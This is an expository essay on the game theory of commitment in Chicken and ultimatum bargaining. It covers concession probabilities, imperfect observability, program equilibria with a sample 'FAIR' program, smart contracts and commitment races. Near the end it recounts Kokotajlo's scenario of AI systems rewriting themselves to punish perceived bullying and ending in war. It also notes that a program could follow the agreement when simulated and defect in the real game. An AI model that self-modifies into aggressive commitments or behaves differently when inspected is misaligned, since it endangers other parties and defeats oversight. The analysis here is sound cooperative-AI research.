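Samin advises an agent never to give way if it knows nothing about the other side's payoffs. In Chicken, this is stricter than necessary if B can offer a fair coin toss. Suppose A gets *W* by winning, *L* by swerving alone and *C* from a crash.

- The coin gives A ½*W* + ½*L*.
- Committing against a B who swerves half the time gives A ½*W* + ½*C*.

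Swerving alone is better than crashing in any game of Chicken, so A prefers the coin whatever the payoffs are. B can therefore swerve half the time knowing nothing about A except that the game is Chicken. B still loses an average of 50.5 against each committed driver, about half what it would lose by always refusing to swerve.

An agent with partial information can do better. Samin suggests a probability low enough that the agent is certain it isn't encouraging the threat, but certainty can cost too much. Suppose 90% of responsive opponents value winning at 5 and the other 10% value it at 10. Swerving 97% of the time deters only the first group, while swerving 94.9% of the time deters both. The lower probability costs B about 2 more each time it meets an unresponsive driver. It is worth it if fewer than about 22% of all opponents are unresponsive. Above that, B does better to let the few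 eager drivers exploit it. (These figures assume that B cannot tell the drivers apart.)

Asking A about its payoffs does not help much, because A wants B's limit to be as high as possible and so gains by exaggerating how bad a crash would be and understating how much it values winning. The limit rises when a crash is worse for A or winning is worth less. If A lost 1,000 in a crash instead of 100, B could swerve 99.7% of the time. If A lost only 10, B would have to stop at 80%.

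### When the other side can try again

In the $4 example, a rejected proposer gets nothing. If the proposer can make another offer, using the same acceptance rates is a mistake. Suppose the proposer offers $1, which the responder accepts five times in nine, and offers an even split if refused. The proposer averages 9 × 5/9 + 5 × 4/9, or about $7.22, and the responder averages $2.78. Ignoring unfair offers after the first refusal doesn't help, because the second offer here is fair. A responder who treats every offer separately is even easier to exploit, since the proposer can start at $1 and raise the offer until the responder accepts.

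The formula still works if *C* includes whatever the other side gets after a refusal. In this example *C* is $5, so *F* − *C* is zero and the responder should reject every unfair first offer. Yudkowsky makes the same point about a proposer who could deal with someone else. If the proposer expects $3 from that other deal, *C* is $3. If $5 is still its fair payoff, the limit on the probability of accepting a $4 offer falls from 5/6 to 2/3.

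The responder may not know whether an offer is final, and the proposer can exploit that. *Possibly-Final Offers* (Miller, Piankov and Zeckhauser, 2005) studies a seller who, if the buyer rejects an offer, ends the negotiation with some probability and otherwise returns with a better price. This can earn the seller more when the buyer dislikes risk, and with an extremely risk-averse buyer the seller does almost as well as if it knew the buyer's highest price. Suppose a proposer in the ultimatum game offers $1 and, if refused, ends the game with probability *r* and otherwise offers $5. Then *C* is 5(1 − *r*), and the limit is 5*r*/(4 + 5*r*). That is 5/9 when the first offer is certainly final, about 38% when *r* is one half, and zero when a fair offer is sure to follow. The responder has to estimate *r*, which the proposer has an incentive to exaggerate.

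Samin suggests refusing the opening offers, explaining the rule, and bargaining until the other side will not improve its terms. The agent then uses the formula once, on that last offer. However, people sometimes improve an offer for innocent reasons. A buyer may have tried another seller and found the prices higher than expected, or learned something new about the goods. An agent that refuses to reopen talks will miss some good deals, but if it does reopen them, other buyers can pretend to have learned something. Nobody discussing Samin's proposal had a rule that handled both cases.

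### Drawing the number

A driver who swerves 97% of the time looks much like one who always swerves, since it has a little over a one-half chance of meeting 22 committed opponents without a crash. Other drivers therefore cannot learn B's probability just by watching. B is also strongly tempted to cheat, because once the opponent's wheel is gone and the draw comes up "go straight", B would rather draw again.

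A will not object, because A also prefers that B swerve. An honest draw matters to people who may meet B later, or who would otherwise share the road with more committed drivers, so they need to be able to check the draw.

B has to draw the number after A commits, from a source that neither driver controls. If A can see the result before committing, A will throw away the wheel only when the result is "swerve", and will collect 5 each time.

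*Probabilistic Negotiation* shows how people skip these precautions when they trust each other. Its author runs a risk analytics team at a financial technology company and wanted an accurate performance rating. The author gave the boss a list of the chances of staying at the company:

- 100% after the highest rating
- 90% after an average one
- 70% after a below-average one
- 50% after being put on an improvement plan

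The rating came back average, the author rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die, and stayed. The boss did not see the roll. The author explained in the comments that after a bad roll it would have been better to look for another job quietly. The author had offered to use a random number generator with a hashed seed, meaning that the boss would receive a code computed from the generator's secret starting number and could later check that nobody had changed it. The boss thought this was unnecessary. (A hash alone would not have been enough, since the author could have tried several starting numbers and kept one that gave the right answer. Letting the boss add a number after receiving the code would prevent this.)

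One reader of the essay warned that in most workplaces this would earn an employee a reputation for playing nasty games. Another raised the harder problem that a boss who had already fixed the rating could simply wish the employee good luck with the die. Under the rule, the employee still rolls at the same odds rather than always staying, because those odds are what should have discouraged the boss from committing first.

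### What counts as fair

So far *F* has come from the coin. This is hard to dispute in the symmetric game, because any standard that treats the drivers alike and wastes nothing gives each of them 2. Once their payoffs differ, the choice of standard affects how often B should give way. Yudkowsky left this choice open in 2013 and assumed a "magical" definition of a fair outcome. The choice is difficult partly because the drivers' payoffs have no common unit. Doubling all of A's payoffs leaves A's preferences unchanged, so adding or comparing the two drivers' payoffs means little without some further convention. The concession formula avoids this problem, because doubling A's payoffs leaves the fraction unchanged, but a standard for *F* has to deal with it.

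*Stability, Fairness and random walks in the bargaining problem* (Kapeller and Steinerberger, 2017) treats two solutions as canonical. Both start from a fallback, which is what the sides get if they fail to agree.

- The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over the fallback.
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain without pushing the other below the fallback.

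The Shapley value applies when the sides can pay each other. Each participant's value is the amount it adds when it joins the group, averaged over all the orders in which the participants could join. Hart and Mas-Colell (1995) show in *Bargaining And Value* that the Shapley value and the Nash solution both follow from a single model of bargaining, applied to different situations.

The ROSE value (for "random-order surplus extraction") is a newer proposal from the online community that discusses Yudkowsky's work. It also averages over random orders, but whoever comes first picks an action and pays the other just enough to cooperate. It is meant to resist threats, so it stays the same if one side acquires a free button that hurts the other.

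All four divide $10 evenly in the ultimatum game. But if the fallback is a crash, they give different results for the Chicken game in which A values winning at 10 and B at 5.

| Standard | A's share of the wins | A's fair payoff | Limit on B's concession probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | All | 10 | 100% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 7 in 11 | 6 | 96.4% |
| ROSE | Half | 4.5 | 95% |
| Shapley, if the drivers can pay each other | All, but A pays B 5.5 | 4.5 | 95% |

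By the Nash standard, A should win every time, and B has no grounds for refusing, because a crash is so bad that any other outcome is a large gain over it. Going from never winning to always winning raises A's gain over a crash from 99 to 110, or about 11%, and lowers B's from 105 to 99, or about 6%. The product of their gains is therefore largest when A always wins. This would be true even if A valued winning at only 5.4 instead of 10. If the drivers use this standard, A has a strong incentive to exaggerate how much it wants to win, whereas A would understate it if the coin were the standard.

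Most of this disagreement comes from treating the crash as the fallback. If the fallback is the mixed equilibrium, the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and ROSE standards all let A win about 46% of the time, and B's limit is 94.6%. The coin has a practical advantage because the drivers can agree on an even chance of winning without knowing how much either of them values winning. If A has chosen a different standard in good faith, B will still sometimes crash into it.

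The ROSE value's guarantee covers harm that a player can inflict unconditionally, but the value's inventor found that the guarantee fails against some conditional threats. Some bargaining games also have more than one ROSE value, so the players have to bargain over which one to use.

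## Making the policy visible and binding

A new British prime minister writes sealed letters to the commanders of the country's nuclear submarines, telling them what to do if a strike has destroyed the government. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* uses these letters as an example of a strategy that carries itself out, provided the commanders obey. But an attacker can only guess what the letters say, so an order to retaliate deters no better than an order to do nothing.

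B's policy for how often to give way also works only if A sees it and believes it is real, and if B cannot drop it after A has thrown out the steering wheel.

### A small error in seeing the first move

Schelling required the other side to be able to see a commitment. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even a small error in what the other side sees can remove the whole advantage of moving first. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, give a small example, told here as a story about two firms. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

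| | Follower makes room | Follower competes |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader expands** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader holds back** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the firms choose at the same time, the leader does better by holding back, whatever the follower does. The follower therefore competes, and the leader gets 3.20. If the follower sees the leader's choice perfectly, the leader expands, the follower makes room, and the leader gets 4.80.

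Now suppose the follower gets a report of the leader's choice that is wrong 1% of the time. If the follower is sure that the leader has expanded, it will treat any report of holding back as an error and make room anyway. But then the leader can hold back in secret and earn 6.40, so the follower can't be sure that the leader has expanded. The only equilibrium in which neither firm randomizes is the one from the simultaneous game, where the leader holds back and the follower competes regardless of the report.

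Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this depends on ruling out mixed strategies. The example also has an equilibrium in which the leader expands 99% of the time. A report of holding back is then equally likely to be true or false, because the leader holds back and is reported correctly as often as it expands and is reported wrongly. After such a report, the follower expects 2.80 from either action, so it is willing to randomize. It makes room about 49% of the time, which leaves the leader indifferent between expanding and holding back. The leader averages about 4.78, and this approaches the full 4.80 as the error shrinks.

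Theorists disagree about which equilibrium to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens offered a theory of equilibrium selection that picks the one near 4.80. Schlag and Oechssler (2001), in *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?*, tried a wide range of learning and evolutionary processes and found that almost all of them admit the outcome without the advantage. For games with more players, Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, showed that at least one subgame perfect outcome nearly always survives a small error, though it need not be the one a given leader wants. (In the laboratory, the experienced players whom Huck and Müller observed mostly kept the advantage.)

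### Why the error hurts B more than A

The leader in this example loses its advantage because it prefers to hold back once the follower makes room. In Chicken, a driver A who throws away the wheel has no such temptation, because going straight is already A's best reply when B swerves. The equilibrium in which A throws away the wheel and B swerves therefore survives any amount of error.

If B can misperceive whether A has a wheel, there is a second equilibrium, in which A swerves and B goes straight even when the wheel appears to be gone. Subgame perfection rules this out when B sees perfectly, because B would be crashing knowingly, but a B with imperfect sight can believe it is mistaken. Going straight is better for B only if the chance that A really has no wheel is below 5/104. If B's sight is wrong 1% of the time, B can dismiss what it sees only if it started out believing that fewer than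 about 1 driver in 2,000 removes the wheel. A can overcome even that belief by making the removal hard to mistake.

B's own policy is much more exposed. Suppose B secretly chooses either always to refuse to yield to a driver without a wheel or always to yield to one, and A gets a report of this choice that is right 99% of the time. If A keeps the wheel, the two drivers can still use the fair coin. One opponent in 100 throws the wheel away regardless of the report.

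1. If A is sure that B refuses, A keeps the wheel whatever the report says.
2. B then has nothing to gain from really being a refuser. By yielding in secret, it saves 99 whenever it meets one of the unresponsive drivers.
3. A can work this out, so A throws away the wheel.

Without randomizing, the only equilibrium left is the one in which B yields and everyone throws away the wheel, which gives B −1. (If there were no unresponsive drivers at all, B would be indifferent in the second step, and the refusing equilibrium would just survive.)

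The reply from van Damme and Hurkens applies here too. In one equilibrium, B chooses to refuse about 74% of the time. A keeps the wheel when it gets a report that B refuses, and throws it away about half the time when it gets a report that B yields. B averages 0.46, which is well above −1 but below the 0.98 it would get if A could see its policy perfectly. If only one report in 1,000 is wrong, B refuses about 97% of the time and averages about 0.95.

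Oddly, A believes the reports in this equilibrium only because some B's do yield. If every B refused, A would ignore signs of weakness, and yielding in secret would become safe again. Reducing the error helps a great deal, because a crash is so bad for A that even a small chance of meeting a B that refuses deters A from removing its steering wheel.

A functional agent can reject the second step if A's confidence comes from working through B's decision procedure, because B then cannot yield in secret. But if A relies on a report, such as B's reputation or an inspector's certificate, changing the policy does not change what A has been told, and a functional B is as tempted to yield secretly as any other agent. The temptation is smaller if B's policy is to give way 97% of the time, since secretly changing to 100% saves only about 3 per committed opponent.

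### Refusing to look

If A's move works only when B sees it, B could decide not to look. *The Fragility of Commitment* suggests that B may do this without any strategic purpose. In many standard games, if the follower must pay even a small cost to observe the leader's action, equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the action were invisible. The logic is close to Bagwell's, since a follower who is already sure what the leader did will not pay to check. The result depends on the players being fully rational, and commitment regains its value when they sometimes make mistakes. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, studies contests in which the follower chooses how precise an observation to buy, and finds a mixed equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment.

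In Chicken, suppose B wears a blindfold and the drivers toss their coin over the radio. If A keeps the wheel, A gets 2. If A throws it away, B still follows the coin, so A gets −47.5 and B gets −50.5, the same as if B had a policy of swerving half the time. If A knows about the blindfold, it therefore keeps the wheel. B does not have to resist a temptation to swerve at the last moment, because it never learns that the wheel is gone.

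Like being out of reach, the blindfold works only if A knows about it. B has a reason to peek, because peeking would improve its payoff by 99 in each meeting where the coin told it to go straight at a driver who could not turn. If A suspects that B peeks, A will throw the wheel away in the hope of being seen. B therefore has to prove that it cannot see, instead of proving what its policy is, and this may be easier for a person in a car than for software with many sources of information. The blindfold also prevents B from seeing boulders, so B follows the coin and hits half of them.

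A can also refuse to look. If learning B's policy would make A keep the wheel, A may prefer to throw it away before finding out. B can't stop this, but it can make its policy so easy to discover that an opponent who doesn't know it must have deliberately avoided learning it.

### What a commitment can depend on

Throwing away the wheel is an unconditional commitment to one action. Renou's *Commitment games* (2009) studies a looser kind, in which players first rule out some of their actions and then play with the rest. Ishii's *Commitment games revisited* (2022) illustrates it with this table.

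| | Player 2 picks a | Player 2 picks b |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 picks a** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 picks b** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Player 1 always prefers b, so both players pick b and get 1. If player 1 gives up b beforehand, player 2 picks a, and both get 2. This commitment helps both players, though player 1 gives up the chance of a 3.

The number of times players can give up actions can also matter. In another of Ishii's games, with five actions each, the players get 1 each without commitments. With one round of commitments and no randomizing, they can get at most 2 each. With four rounds, they can take turns discarding the actions that tempt them to betray each other, and end up with 9 and 10. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes a similar process as disarmament, in which each side verifies the other's last reduction before making its own.

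This does little to help B, which needs a commitment that depends on what A does. Such commitments can contradict each other. Suppose A binds itself to do the opposite of whatever B does, while B binds itself to do the same as A. If A swerves, B must swerve, so A must go straight. No pair of actions satisfies both commitments. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise a product at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50.

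Their solution is to make each commitment depend on the other side's commitment, not on the action that results from it. A commitment device *d* is a rule that gives one definite action *r*(*d*′) for every device *d*′ the other side could choose. Each shop's advertisement would then have to state a price for every advertisement the competitor might print, including an identical one, and the newspaper would reject any that did not.

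Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a divorce that has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. Each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, who is always aggressive, or a flexible one, who cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive toward everyone else. If both hire flexible lawyers, the lawyers cooperate, and neither spouse gains by switching, because the other's lawyer would then be aggressive. A spouse can also go without a lawyer, but the other side's lawyer then knows only that this spouse has not committed, and cannot respond to what the spouse privately intends to do.

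Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a rich enough set of devices, two players can reach any average payoffs the game allows, as long as each gets at least what they can guarantee themselves. In the Chicken table, that minimum is −1, because a driver can always swerve. The coin's average of 2 for each driver is therefore possible in equilibrium, but so is 5 for A and −1 for B, the exploitation B wants to avoid. Conditional commitments make fair agreements possible, but the drivers still have to settle which agreement to use.

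They also remove the need for a trusted person to toss the coin. Each driver submits a sealed number, either 1 or 2, with a contract under which A goes straight if the numbers match and B goes straight if they differ. A driver who picks 1 or 2 with equal probability has an even chance of winning, whatever number the other submits. For drivers without envelopes, Kalai and colleagues suggest publishing a large number that is the product of either two or three primes. In practice, only the person who created the number can tell how many primes it has until that person reveals them.

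### Programs that read each other

A computer program can serve as a conditional commitment if the other side can read it. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz analyzed games in which each player submits a program that takes the other program's code as input and chooses the player's action. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that this avoids the question of how the programs should reason, because the people who submit them are playing an ordinary game whose moves are programs.

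In the prisoner's dilemma, the simplest cooperative program compares the other side's code with its own, cooperates if they are identical, and otherwise defects. When both players submit it, both cooperate, and neither gains by switching programs because the other's program would then defect. But the comparison fails if one copy has an extra blank line, and the two programs then merely defect on each other. Similar programs built for Chicken, which follow the coin against a copy and go straight against anyone else, would both go straight and crash.

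Researchers have looked for sturdier designs, such as programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other side will. Caspar Oesterheld proposed a simpler program, which cooperates 1% of the time and otherwise runs the opponent's program and copies its move. The 1% keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever. A program for Chicken can use the same idea, except that it must not copy an opponent who goes straight. In this version, the drivers have already tossed a public coin that tells one side to go straight and the other to swerve.

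```
FAIR(own_code, other_code, coin):
    mine   = the action the coin gives this side
    theirs = the action the coin gives the other side

    with probability 1%:
        return mine

    forecast = run other_code(other_code, own_code, coin)

    if theirs == SWERVE and forecast == STRAIGHT:
        return SWERVE with probability 94%, otherwise STRAIGHT

    return mine
```

Two copies of FAIR both follow the coin, and each gets an average payoff of 2. Each copy simulates the other, which simulates the first again, and so on for about 100 layers on average, until one layer hits the 1% branch and returns the action the coin assigned it. In every layer above, the simulated opponent follows the coin, so that layer follows it too.

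Against a program that consists only of "return STRAIGHT", FAIR behaves differently depending on the toss.

- In half the meetings, the coin favors the fixed program. FAIR swerves, and the fixed program gets 5, as it would have anyway.
- In the other half, the coin told the fixed program to swerve. FAIR swerves about 93% of the time, once the 1% branch is included, and they crash in the remaining 7%. The fixed program averages about −2.3 here, when it could have had −1 by obeying.

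Overall, the fixed program averages 1.36. Its owner would have gotten 2 by submitting FAIR, and so gains nothing by removing the program's ability to swerve. The 94% comes from the formula for the concession probability. When the coin assigns the other side to swerve, that side's fair payoff is −1, so the limit is 99/105, or about 94.3%.

Randomizing doesn't help the opponent either. A program that goes straight only some of the time when told to swerve will often go straight when FAIR's forecast was "swerve", so both go straight. FAIR's choice depends on what the other program does, so differences in wording don't affect it. FAIR treats a program that goes straight against anything except an exact copy of itself the same way it treats the fixed one.

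FAIR averages −4.4 against the fixed program, whereas always swerving would give it −1. FAIR also can't determine from the code whether the owner chose a fixed program to exploit others or had never thought about them. An opponent that can detect whether it is running in a simulation could follow the coin in simulation and go straight in the actual game. If an opponent never returns an answer, FAIR will keep waiting, so a real version needs a time limit.

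An agent that opens itself to inspection can also reveal more than its policy. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which one country proposes a division of territory to another, which may be strong or weak. The second country could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point that the first country could attack. A strong country therefore keeps them out, and if the first country thinks weakness is likely enough, it offers too little and they go to war. The paper adds devices that disclose private information only to a counterpart whose own device meets the right conditions. The countries can then avoid war, because the strong country reveals its private information only to a neighbor that has bound itself not to exploit the weak point.

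### When others can commit first

Program games usually assume that both sides submit their programs at the same time. If A submits first and B's owner reads A's program before writing B's, the owner is like a driver in Chicken who sees that the other driver has thrown away the steering wheel. The order matters for smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain, a public record shared among many computers. Once a smart contract is deployed, anyone can read it and nobody controls its execution. It therefore comes close to giving B the visible, binding policy it needs, but it is equally useful to A.

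*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* examines which games would stay the same if players could make such commitments in turn, each able to depend on later ones. The paper calls a game "Stackelberg resilient" to one committer if letting any one player commit this way does not change the set of equilibrium payoffs. Resilience to two committers requires the same for every pair of players, in either order, and so on for larger groups.

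Chicken fails with one contract. So does a game in which one player can keep a coin or hand it over, and the other can then destroy them both. The threat to do so if the first player keeps the coin would otherwise be empty, but a contract makes it binding.

Some games can withstand commitment by one player but not by two. The paper gives an abstract example with three players, here called Ida, Joe and Kim. Ida moves first. If she goes left, Kim chooses how the game ends, and if she goes right, Joe does. The table ranks the outcomes for each player, with 4 as the best.

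| Ida's move | Next move | Ida | Joe | Kim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Kim goes left | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Left | Kim goes right | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Right | Joe goes left | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Right | Joe goes right | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Without commitments, Ida goes right and Joe goes left, which is the best outcome for both Joe and Kim. This doesn't change if only one player can commit. But if Ida commits first and Joe second, Ida can commit to going left unless Joe commits to going right. If she goes left, Kim will go right, which is Joe's worst outcome. So Joe gives in, and Ida gets her best outcome at the expense of the other two.

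Kim can rescue Joe only if she commits before Ida does. Kim binds herself to go left if Ida makes that threat. Joe prefers that outcome to giving in, so Ida's threat no longer works and she doesn't make it. If Kim commits last, the rescue fails. By then Joe has already decided whether to give in, and if he has refused, going left would only hurt Kim, so Joe foresees that she won't do it. The paper proves in general that a game resilient to some number of committers is also resilient to fewer, so adding one more at the end never restores resilience. An ally's promise to stand by B is therefore much more useful if it is already in force when A considers throwing away the wheel.

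The paper's version of the submarine story shows how the same move could defeat B's policy. Spies tell the prime minister that the enemy has ordered its own submarines to strike if the letters call for retaliation. The prime minister must then either order retaliation and bring on an attack, or forbid it and leave the country open to one. A could likewise deploy a contract that goes straight unless B adopts a particular program that always yields. The contract only has to check whether B has deployed the exact text A demanded, so it doesn't need to work out how B's program behaves, which no algorithm can do in general.

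Checking a game for resilience is practical when two players take turns and see every move. An algorithm works up from the ends of the game tree, listing the outcomes that the first committer can bring about. That player can force an outcome on the other by threatening to bring about one that the other likes less. With three players who cannot see everything, the problem is NP-hard even when only one player can commit. The proof turns any logic circuit into a game in which the first player gains by committing only if some setting of the circuit's inputs makes it output "true". A fast general test for resilience would therefore determine whether any circuit has such a setting, and could also be used to solve a huge class of other problems. With no limit on the number of players, the problem is at least as hard as any in PSPACE, a still larger class.

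A designer can still check particular cases, and the paper compares two contracts that hold a buyer's money until delivery. In one, both sides leave a deposit, and a buyer who disputes the delivery of the correct item loses it. Suppose the item is worth $100 to the buyer, the price is $60 and the deposit is $20. The seller deploys a contract that commits it to sending the wrong item unless the buyer binds itself to dispute a correct delivery. The buyer gets $20 by complying and nothing by refusing, so it complies and loses $20 compared with an honest sale. The seller earns the same as in an honest sale, so the threat harms the buyer without exploiting it in the sense used here, and only a seller with some malice would make it.

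The other contract, in which a fallible outside judge settles disputes, is resilient. The judge might wrongly side with a buyer who makes a false dispute, so the seller no longer wants to force one, and the seller's threat is also too weak to work. The two contracts do the same job, and each had a security proof that did not cover commitments made beforehand.

### Commitments that bind only if everyone agrees

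B would not have to worry about who commits first if nobody could commit alone. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, built such a system for learning agents. At each step, every agent proposes its next action, sees all the proposals, and decides whether to commit to the joint plan. If all commit, the environment makes them carry it out. If any agent declines, they all choose their actions freely.

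The agents learn separate rules for proposing, for committing and for acting without an agreement. Each tries to increase its own long-run payoff, and in training it accounts for how its proposals affect whether the others will commit. Some versions also penalize proposals that would leave anyone worse off than they would be without an agreement.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it, while their chance of cooperating without an agreement fell to zero. Agents trained separately with a standard method learned to defect, as did agents that could offer each other payments. The new agents also learned to stay back in a 16-step game on a line of squares, where each agent gained by advancing on the other but both did better if both stayed back. Agents trained with the comparison methods did not learn this. In a game of contributing to a common fund,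 groups of up to 10 agents reached agreement more than 99% of the time. When a partner kept proposing defection, the agents rejected the plan and defected too.

The result closest to Chicken comes from a game in which one agent can gain 2 only if the other loses 1, so no single-step deal benefits both. When Zhu and colleagues let the agents commit to several steps at once, the agents learned to take turns winning. Drivers who met repeatedly could do the same in Chicken and average 2 each, as they would with the coin.

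The main experiments do not include Chicken, where there are reasons to expect more trouble. An agent accepts a plan if it beats what would happen without one. In the prisoner's dilemma, both agents do badly without an agreement, so both want one. In Chicken, the agents might learn that A always goes straight without an agreement and B always swerves. A then gets 5, the highest payoff in the game, and has no reason to commit to anything else. The agents also can propose only definite actions, not a coin toss, although Zhu and colleagues suggest extending the system to random plans. Finally, the rule that everyone must agree covers only commitments made through the system, so A could still throw its steering wheel out of the window before the negotiation starts.

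## When both sides commit

If throwing away the steering wheel pays for A, it pays for B too, so each driver wants to do it before the other does. Suppose each driver decides at home the night before whether to remove the wheel, without knowing what the other is doing, and that they will toss the coin if both wheels are still in place. If B removes its wheel with probability *p*, A expects

- from removing its own: 5(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 5 − 105*p*
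- from keeping it: 2(1 − *p*) − *p* = 2 − 3*p*

Removing the wheel is better if *p* is below 3/102, or 1 in 34. The decision the night before is therefore itself a game of Chicken. In the equilibrium where both randomize, each driver removes the wheel one time in 34, and they crash about once in 1,156 meetings.

That requires each driver to know accurately how often the other removes the wheel. A driver who waits until morning to find out may learn that the other has already removed it, and will then have to give way. So each has a reason to decide earlier, with less information. This is a commitment race, in which each side gains by committing before it learns what the other has committed to.

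### Committing before thinking

In *The Commitment Races problem*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) worked out where this leads for agents he calls consequentialists. These are the agents that always make the best reply. They consider only the expected consequences of the options they have now, not how those options came about.

1. Such an agent will threaten anyone who is likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate.
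2. It will also give in to a credible threat, unless it has a reputation worth protecting.
3. When two of these agents meet, the one that commits first can therefore largely control what the other does.
4. So each wants to commit as soon as possible, although both would do better if they first learned more about the world and each other.
5. If both commit without knowing what the other has done, the commitments may clash, and then neither agent can back out.

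Kokotajlo adds that which agent commits "first" depends on which commitments each has learned about when it chooses, not on clock time. Suppose A seals its policy on Monday and B seals one on Friday. If A predicted B's policy beforehand and allowed for it, while B never considered A, then B went first.

Thinking is risky for B because B can discover A's commitments by working out what a driver like A would have decided, as well as by spying on A. If B will give way to any commitment it discovers, it does better to commit before thinking about what A would do. Becoming updateless early is an extreme case of committing early, and Kokotajlo compares it to making a great many commitments at once. He once resolved to be updateless himself and is now glad that he had no way to bind himself to it.

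In his example of how this could end badly, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet and end up in all-out war, though each only meant to defend itself.

Kokotajlo argues that agents may fail to foresee this, however clever they later become, because the race to commit pushes them to decide before they have thought it through. He also responds to the objection that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people today. People can't bind themselves at will, he says, whereas a program can alter its own code, and an AI may also be harder to retaliate against. He was not certain that the problem was a big one when he wrote the essay, but a year later he called it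 one of the most important things to think about.

One reader suggested committing only to a procedure. When the agent meets a bargaining partner, the two would first agree on the facts and then apply some bargaining solution to them. The agent could then keep learning about the world after committing. But it would still have to choose in advance which solutions it would accept, and the two AI systems in Kokotajlo's example went to war over that choice.

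### How bargaining breaks down

Schelling described bargaining as a struggle in which each side tries to bind itself to a favorable position. Crawford (1982) was the first to model this struggle formally, in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*. In his model, two sides announce demands at the same time. If the demands add up to more than there is to divide, each side privately learns the penalty it would suffer for backing down, then either sticks to its demand or accepts what the other side has offered. If both stick, they get nothing.

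In *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, Dutta (2011) analyzes a simple version with a pie of size 1. The penalty for backing down is either zero or larger than the whole pie, and *q* is the probability of the larger penalty. For any *q*, there is an equilibrium in which the talks break down with probability *q*². If *q* is below one half, every equilibrium has some risk of breakdown.

The reason is easiest to see when both costs become public, and Dutta gets the same results in that case. Suppose *q* is 30% and both sides plan to ask for half. A considers asking for 95% instead.

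- With probability 30%, A can't back down. B concedes if it can, which is 70% of the time, and A gets 0.95.
- With probability 70%, A can back down for free and take the half that B's demand leaves.

A averages about 0.55, more than the half it would have had, and B has the same incentive. If both ask for 95%, then 9% of the time neither can back down and they lose the whole pie.

In a 2008 model by Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen, each side can try to bind itself to a demand at a small cost, and each attempt succeeds with a fixed probability *q*. If *q* is below 1, ruling out strategies that are worse whatever the other side does leaves only one outcome, in which both sides claim the whole pie and the talks break down with probability *q*². If A tries to claim everything and succeeds, B gets nothing whether or not B has bound itself. If A fails, B is better off having bound itself, so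 B risks only the small cost of trying. If attempts never fail, the model has three outcomes: A takes everything, B takes everything, or there is a high chance of conflict. The argument also assumes that the sides can attempt commitments only before they start negotiating, as *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* notes.

Drivers in Chicken have more to lose from a clash than bargainers in the breakdown models. Suppose each driver can try to remove its steering wheel and succeeds with probability *q*. If A is certain to try, B gains by trying too only if *q* is below 1 in 34, so A's attempt deters B unless such attempts are very unreliable. The breakdown models fit disputes over amounts better, because a side in such a dispute can raise its demand until the other has nothing left to protect.

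But raising a demand can backfire. If A asks for nearly everything, B gains little by conceding and is more likely to stick. Ellingsen and Miettinen's model rules this out by fixing the chance of success. Dutta allows for it by letting the cost of backing down take any value in a range and having both sides observe the costs with a slight error. Breakdown then disappears if both sides face the same uncertain cost, or if their costs are independent and tend to be high enough. *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2021) lets talks continue after a failed round and makes larger concessions cost more. Bargainers who know each other well enough to avoid obviously wasteful plans agree at once, while others may open with extreme demands and soften them over time. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) lets commitments wear off, so incompatible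 ones cause a delay until one lapses.

People may do better than the theory predicts. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had pairs of people divide 12 euros in an ultimatum game. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, both players could first simultaneously bind themselves to a minimum share. A self-interested proposer gains nothing by doing so, and the responder should then claim 10. Instead, both sides mostly bound themselves to about half. In later rounds they wasted almost no money, while players who could not commit still wasted some. Commitments in this experiment always held, so it does not test the 2008 model. The players also had an obvious standard to commit to, which bargainers often lack.

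### Taking away the prize

Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo that commitment races happen only between agents that behave foolishly when an opponent appears committed. Under his own rule for giving way, an excessive demand is worth no more to the opponent than a fair one, even if the opponent commits to it earlier.

In Chicken, this removes the incentive to commit first. A driver who commits first against an agent that gives way 97% of the time gets 1.85 on average, less than the 2 from the coin flip.

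Kokotajlo agreed that agents that deserve to be called rational would probably cope. They are not consequentialists in his narrow sense, so his argument was not about them. But he wasn't confident that people would build such agents. Experts asked what rationality is will usually recommend something like making the best reply. That works well in settings without opponents, so an AI system might learn it early and be caught in a race before it can change. He also noted that the incentives can reverse, because aggressive commitments work well if most opponents make the best reply but lead to many fights if most have defenses.

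### The aggressor's version of the argument

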